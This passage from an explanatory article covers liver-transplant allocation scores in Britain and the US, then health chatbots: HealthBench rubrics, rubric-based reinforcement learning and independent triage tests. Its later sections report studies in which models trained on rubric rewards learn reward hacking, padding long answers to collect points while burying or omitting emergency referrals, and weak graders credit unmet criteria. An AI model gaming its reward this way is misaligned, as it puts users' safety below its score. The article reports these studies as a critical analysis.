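| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 14% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% | 11% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 12% |
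| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 13% (first half of year) |

The improvement in the first year was large, but some of it may have come from extra transplants instead of better ranking. The later one-year figures are arguably stronger evidence for the score because there were fewer livers to share. Transplants from brain-dead donors fell from 819 in the year before the scheme to an average of about 660 a year since. The share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year rose to 12% in 2020/21, during the pandemic, but has since been 8% to 9%, slightly below its level before the scheme. A ranking based largely on urgency should achieve this.

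Over two years, however, most of the advantage disappears. The latest two-year figures are close to those from before the scheme, and patients who don't get a liver in the first year remain at risk in the second. A comparison over time also can't show how many people would have died if centres had distributed the same livers under the old rules.

The death figures also cannot settle the complaint about age. In the invented example, giving the liver to the 60-year-old reduces the expected number of deaths over the next year or two, even if the 25-year-old would have gained decades more life from it.

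### Patients whose suffering is not life-threatening

Some people need a new liver for reasons that a survival score can't measure. Their disease may make them itch so badly that they can't sleep or work, or cause recurring bile duct infections. Such a patient might expect to live 4.7 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.6 with one, because the operation has risks. The patient's score would be −0.1, which would rank them near the bottom for every liver, even if a transplant would end the itching.

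The scheme therefore has a separate list for conditions classed as *variant syndromes*. When a suitable liver has not gone to a higher-priority patient, a computer randomly assigns it to one of two lists. The liver has a 90% chance of going to the main list, which ranks patients by benefit, and a 10% chance of going to the variant list, which ranks them by waiting time. By September 2025, the draw had sent 491 of 4,910 livers to the variant list, or between five and six a month nationwide.

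Waiting time is easy to measure, but it doesn't reflect how much someone is suffering. If patients are ranked by waiting time, a woman who sleeps two hours a night ranks below a man with milder symptoms who joined the list a week earlier. In the joint statement, one patient who was on the variant list for itching describes struggling to wash and dress, and fearing detention in a psychiatric hospital because of the lack of sleep. The patient received a transplant two years after assessment and could live normally again. Others describe giving up work or having suicidal thoughts while they waited. These accounts show how severe the suffering can be, but they can't establish how common it is.

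Patients on the main list can suffer in the same ways, but the score does not account for this. *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support's response to the review, argues that this disadvantages people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts. It says that they wait longer and that the score does not adequately reflect their burden.

### What a one-in-ten share implies

The service bases the 10% on the proportion of new adult registrations that are for variant syndromes. Since the scheme began, variant patients have made up about 7.5% of registrations on the two lists and have received 8% of the livers that centres accepted for named patients on those lists. The draw has therefore given patients in both groups about the same chance of getting a liver this way, although the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes variant syndromes as a lower priority.

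This avoids setting a rate between relief and survival, as the designers of the sedation reward had to do, but each draw still involves a trade-off. Suppose a transplant would add 3.2 years to the expected life of the patient at the top of the main list. It would shorten the itching patient's expected life by 0.1 years but free the next 4.6 years from itching. Giving the liver to the itching patient gives up 3.3 years of expected life for 4.6 years of relief, which values a year of relief at 0.7 years of life or more. If the liver goes to the main list, the scheme makes the opposite choice between the same two people. The 10% share therefore doesn't imply any consistent value for relief, and instead treats each registration as an equal claim on the supply of livers.

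The share also depends on whom doctors register. Variant syndromes fell from 9% of adult registrations in the year before the scheme to 5% in 2020/21, then rose to 10% in 2024/25. If doctors stopped registering people for itching because the wait was too long, the recorded need would fall, and the service might then reduce the share.

The patient organisations want quality of life to count throughout the scheme. One method would be to multiply each expected year of life by a quality rating from 0 to 1. If the itching patient's life were rated 0.4 before a transplant and 0.9 after it, the score would rise from −0.1 to about 2.3 (4.6 × 0.9 − 4.7 × 0.4). With ratings of 0.5 and 0.9, the 60-year-old would score about 3.3 and still come first, but the itching patient would have a realistic chance on the main list.

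The organisations acknowledge that quality of life is hard to measure in a way that allows fair comparisons between diseases. The ratings could also disadvantage someone with a disability that a transplant wouldn't change, because each year that person gained would count for less in the score. The service could limit this problem by rating only symptoms that a new liver would relieve, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give those symptoms relative to the risk of death.

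### Exception points in the United States

The American system ranks most adults by MELD, a score for how urgently they need a liver, and adjusts the score in unusual cases. According to OPTN, the national transplant network, a transplant programme can request an exception when the calculated score does not accurately reflect a patient's medical urgency. The National Liver Review Board considers these requests. HRSA's *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (2026) explains that many exception scores depend on the median score at which patients around the donor's hospital receive transplants.

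If the median is 28 and a patient's exception score is 25, the patient ranks above people with a calculated score of 24 and below those with 26. This makes the trade-off with urgency explicit, while the British draw keeps the two groups apart. It also means a badly chosen exception score can move a whole group of patients too far up or down the list.

The American rules have tended to favour people with liver cancer. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* reports that they still have an advantage over other patients in waiting times, transplant rates and death rates. They have this advantage even though their exception scores are capped, delayed and tied to the local median. Exceptions also suit severe itching poorly, because the stated reason for granting one is medical urgency, and a patient who can't sleep because of itching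 may be in little danger of dying.

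## Health chatbots: urgency and missing information

The British liver score uses a fixed list of measurements, but a health chatbot receives only what the user types, and the user may leave out the most important symptom. The chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that developers train first to continue human-written text and then to give answers that people or grading programs approve of. This approval is a proxy for good advice, but a poor one when the person judging an answer can't tell whether it is safe.

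### The treatment problem and the chat problem

Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, separates two problems that are easy to confuse. In the *treatment problem*, the aim is a policy for choosing a treatment *T*, given a patient's characteristics *X*, that maximizes

E[*U*(*T*, *X*)].

*U* is the patient's utility, or how good the result is for the patient overall. For a statin, it would include strokes and heart attacks avoided as well as side effects such as muscle damage. In the *chat problem*, the aim is a policy for giving an answer *A* to a question *Q* that maximizes

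E[*S*(*A*, *Q*)] − λ × (distance from human-like text).

*S* is how much the user values the answer. The last term resembles the penalties that kept the traffic and insulin programs close to a trusted policy, but it keeps the chatbot close to the way people write.

Suppose a man asks whether he can stop taking his statin because his legs ache. A friendly reply telling him to stop may please him, but whether the advice was good depends partly on whether he has a heart attack in the next five years, which his rating of the reply can't reflect. Weisenthal also cites evidence that ChatGPT's medical recommendations differed between users asking as healthcare providers and as insurance agents. Giving them different answers can be a good solution to the chat problem, because those users want different things, but the best treatment for the patient is the same whoever is asking.

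People often like advice because it helps them, so Weisenthal goes too far in calling *S* and *U* unrelated. But a user who doesn't know that a symptom is dangerous can't rate a reply lower for missing the danger.

Training a model on doctors' notes instead would not solve the treatment problem either, because the model would learn to imitate doctors' plans, including their mistakes, without any information about whether the plans helped. Follow-up notes could supply some of that information, but some patients never return, and doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment would distort the results, as they did in the sepsis and sedation records. Nobody can ethically try out treatments on patients the way chatbot developers can try different answers on users and learn from their reactions.

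### HealthBench and its criteria

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a test called HealthBench in May 2025. TechRound reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on it and that it contains 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending with a question for the model to answer. Doctors wrote a *rubric*, or checklist of criteria, for each conversation. Each of the 48,562 criteria either awards up to 10 points or deducts points for something harmful. OpenAI uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to check which criteria an answer meets. The score, from 0 to 1, is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

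HLTH (2025) lists seven themes, including emergency referrals and *context seeking*, which covers whether the model asks for missing facts that the answer depends on. The rubric can therefore directly include urgency and missing information in the objective, with weights that doctors chose.

In an invented example, a 58-year-old man writes that he has had a tight chest and cold sweats for an hour and asks which antacid works fastest. Reply A compares two antacids accurately and clearly, and suggests seeing a doctor if he feels no better tomorrow. Reply B says, "Call an ambulance now. These symptoms could mean a heart attack."

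| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +10 | No | Yes |
| Explains that this could be a heart attack | +5 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about other symptoms or heart disease | +2 | No | No |
| Suggests waiting to see if the symptoms pass | −8 | Yes | No |

Reply A earns 3 points and loses 8, and the total of −5 counts as 0. Reply B earns 18 of a possible 20 points and scores 0.9. A user who only wanted to know about antacids might still have preferred reply A.

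### Turning a rubric into a reward

Developers can use the same kind of checklist to train a model. The model writes several answers to a question, and a grader marks each criterion as met or not. The points become the reward, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely.

Models trained this way can score well. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3-32B learned from grades it gave its own answers to easier HealthBench conversations, then outscored OpenAI's o3 on the hard ones. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses 4,000 of the conversations for training and the other 1,000 for testing, with Qwen3-32B as the main grader. *RubricsTree* (2026) uses only HealthBench's *consensus criteria* for training. These are criteria on which the doctors strongly agreed, such as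 when to refer someone to emergency care.

Writing a new rubric for every question is expensive. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) develops reusable criteria and reports that models trained on them performed competitively with models trained on criteria people wrote for each question. However, *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites a benchmark on which model-written rubrics still fall short of expert-written ones.

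A higher HealthBench score is evidence that a model meets more of the doctors' criteria, but these experiments did not test what happens when people follow the advice. The grader can also be wrong. When a model grades itself, the same misunderstanding can affect both the answer and the grade.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of a weak grader. They trained a model on medical questions with either GPT-4o-mini as the grader or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, which also scored the discharge summaries in the sepsis work. At regular intervals, they had three more capable models check the criteria the grader had newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini, all three models rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The model trained with the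 weak grader reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training reward kept rising.

The grader's most common error, about a third of the total, was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. For example, if the criterion were "tells him to call an ambulance and not to drive himself", a reply that only warned him against driving could earn the points. In another fifth of the errors, the grader accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't meet the criterion. The stronger grader made the same kinds of errors, but only about one-seventh as many.

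### Higher scores and worse advice

Adding up the points would be a problem even with a perfect grader. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 3 points for each of ten less important things, for a total of 40. A long reply that covers all ten but omits the ambulance scores 30/40, or 0.75, while a short reply that includes the ambulance and two of the others scores 16/40, or 0.4.

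*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training can exploit this weakness. Its researchers trained small models on medical rubrics and measured two things. *Coverage* was the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question. *Appropriateness* was the score on the consensus criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training and which check, for example, whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in other text. These are the results for the smaller of two models, with both scores out of 100:

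| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points for each criterion added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, scored in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten, with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training the model on the sum of its rubric points raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria. In another case, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. A language model, not a doctor, graded both coverage and appropriateness. But in two other comparisons, judge models that saw the answers without a rubric also chose the untrained model's answer, in about 66% and 94% of medical pairs.

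The researchers could see the fault in the reward before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded the change in reward. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

Their fix sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of care. A reply earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and doesn't trigger a *failure clause*, such as delaying urgent care. In the ambulance example, suppose the call and two of the lesser criteria form one group worth 16 points. Adding the call to the long reply is now worth 16/40 instead of 10/40, so the model has more reason to include it. But the long reply still scores 24/40 without the call and beats the short one,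 because points from different groups add up. A priority rule that compared replies on the emergency decision first would remove this trade-off, if the grader could judge that decision correctly.

None of the rewards in the table restored appropriateness to its original level. The researchers attribute the untrained model's high score partly to cautious answers that leave out most of what the rubrics require. However, a version trained only to imitate a set of example answers scored 66.3 on appropriateness, with about the same coverage as the best repair. Although its score on a medical exam fell by 5.7 points, these results reflect poorly on rubric rewards in models of this size.

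Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar reversal even with the stronger grader, and attribute it to rubrics that omit important ways to fail. The explanations are compatible. If no criterion penalizes burying the referral, extra material loses no points, and the points it earns can offset those lost for a missing decision.

### Agreement with an oncologist's plan

A reward can also score advice against what a doctor actually decided. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, built one from the records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. The program starts with a one-line summary of the patient. It has five turns to request facts from the record and recommend a first treatment. A language model, GPT-5.2, then gives 0 to 5 points each for gathering information, choosing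 the drugs and explaining the choice. The reward is

(information + drugs + reasoning)/15 − 0.2 if any request was badly formatted − 0.4 if the program made no recommendation.

This reward, unlike one for a single reply, gives credit for asking good questions. It also penalizes recommending too early or continuing to ask after the key facts are known. The drug score depends mainly on agreement with the oncologist's documented plan, but an equivalent treatment also earns substantial credit.

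On 142 patients kept out of training, the best version of a small Llama model averaged 0.609, compared with 0.339 before training and 0.512 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 made no recommendation in about 17% of its attempts. Without the 0.4 penalty for this, the trained model would score about 0.613 and GPT-5.2 about 0.580, so roughly two-thirds of the trained model's lead comes from finishing in time. GPT-5.2 also scored higher on reasoning. It graded the answers in both training and testing and had extracted the oncologists' plans from the notes, so the result depends heavily on how one model interpreted the records.

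Four oncologists also took the test on 34 of the cases. They averaged 2.9 out of 5 for their choice of drugs, while the trained model averaged 3.4. The score measures agreement with the doctor who happened to see the patient, and doctors often disagree about treatment, so the higher score doesn't show that the model chose better treatments. The reward doesn't include patients' survival or side effects, so in Weisenthal's terms the training is closer to imitating medical notes than to solving the treatment problem.

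Chen and colleagues name patients' preferences among the reasons several plans may be defensible. But the structured patient record has no field for preferences, and neither the program's list of permitted questions nor the grader's rubric mentions them. If the program asked about preferences anyway, the retrieval system would return the closest field it had, perhaps the patient's living situation, because it never reports that a fact is missing.

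Suppose a cellist refuses oxaliplatin, which can leave lasting numbness in the fingers, and her oncologist prescribes capecitabine alone. Her preference has affected the plan that the program must match, but the program has no access to that preference or the reason for it. It loses points if it recommends both drugs and earns them if it recommends capecitabine alone, even though it can't base either recommendation on what she wants. The grader also doesn't score doses, although a doctor can also respect a patient's wish to avoid side effects by lowering the dose.

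### Independent tests of urgency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) came out a month later. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls it the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each to the chatbot under 16 conditions, for 960 responses. Three doctors had independently classed the cases as non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or emergency.

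The chatbot *under-triaged* 52% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the doctors did. It *over-triaged* 65% of the non-urgent cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a summary from the American Academy of Family Physicians. It did well on the two middle levels of urgency. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that it also handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well, but told people with diabetic ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure to get checked within 24 to 48 hours, though both conditions can kill within that time.

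A chatbot that told everyone to see a doctor in the next day or two would produce a similar pattern, with good results for moderately urgent cases and errors for the most and least urgent. ChatGPT Health was less crude, since it recognized strokes, but its mistakes in both directions suggest that too little caution wasn't its only problem. The 960 responses also come from only 60 cases, so a few difficult emergencies could account for much of the 52%.

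The test format may have contributed too. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) notes that the chatbot had to answer with a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and ask no clarifying questions. Its experiments indicate that the format affects the answers, so the 52% isn't a direct estimate of how often the chatbot fails real users. However, they don't support the simple claim that natural conversation would fix the errors.

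Another test, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, compared three chatbots on respiratory questions. Each gave 150 responses about urgency, 50 of them to high-risk cases.

| Chatbot | Under-triage, all cases | Under-triage, high-risk cases | Over-triage, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% | 6.7% |
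| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% | 7.3% |

These rates are much lower than those for ChatGPT Health, but the chatbots, cases and scoring all differ, so the comparison doesn't show that chatbots have improved. ChatGPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of under-triage without a higher rate of over-triage, so it didn't achieve that rate just by sending more people to hospital.

Asking a chatbot how sure it is doesn't help much in spotting its mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 emergencies that the chatbots rated as less urgent than they were, all with high confidence. Because 95.6% of all their confidence ratings were high, these ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

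### Missing facts and needless visits

Real users often leave out facts that affect how urgent their case is. A parent may write only "My baby has a fever", although a fever in a baby under three months old needs urgent medical attention and the same fever in an older child often doesn't. English ambulance call handlers begin with questions about consciousness and breathing for a similar reason. The ChatGPT Health test banned clarifying questions, so it couldn't measure whether the chatbot would ask for a missing fact. The psychiatric test allowed only one turn. Neither test measured how much performance drops when users give partial information, or how much of that loss a good question restores.

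Caution alone can't make up for the missing facts. If a reward penalizes missed emergencies and nothing else, the best policy is to send everyone to hospital. Unnecessary visits take up users' time, worry them and, in some countries, leave them with a large bill. *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* notes that they also put pressure on local health services. People with real emergencies may then wait longer. Users who are told to go to hospital every time may also stop taking the advice seriously.

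In an invented example, 400 people send a chatbot the same vague message, and 20 of them have an emergency. Sending everyone to hospital causes 380 needless visits. Suppose the chatbot instead asks one question. Of the 100 people who answer yes, 17 have an emergency, and of the 300 who answer no, 3 do. If the chatbot sends only the people who answer yes, there are 83 needless visits and 3 missed emergencies.

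The better policy depends on how much weight a missed emergency gets. If it counts as much as 49 needless visits, sending everyone is as bad as 380 needless visits, and asking is as bad as 83 + 3 × 49, or 230. If it counts as more than 99 needless visits, the chatbot should still send everyone, because the three missed emergencies outweigh the 297 needless visits that asking would avoid. A second question might separate those three people from the rest.

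For the man with a tight chest and cold sweats, however, the chatbot already has enough information to advise calling an ambulance. It should do so before it asks him anything else, and a rubric that gives points for asking questions should not reward it for delaying that advice.
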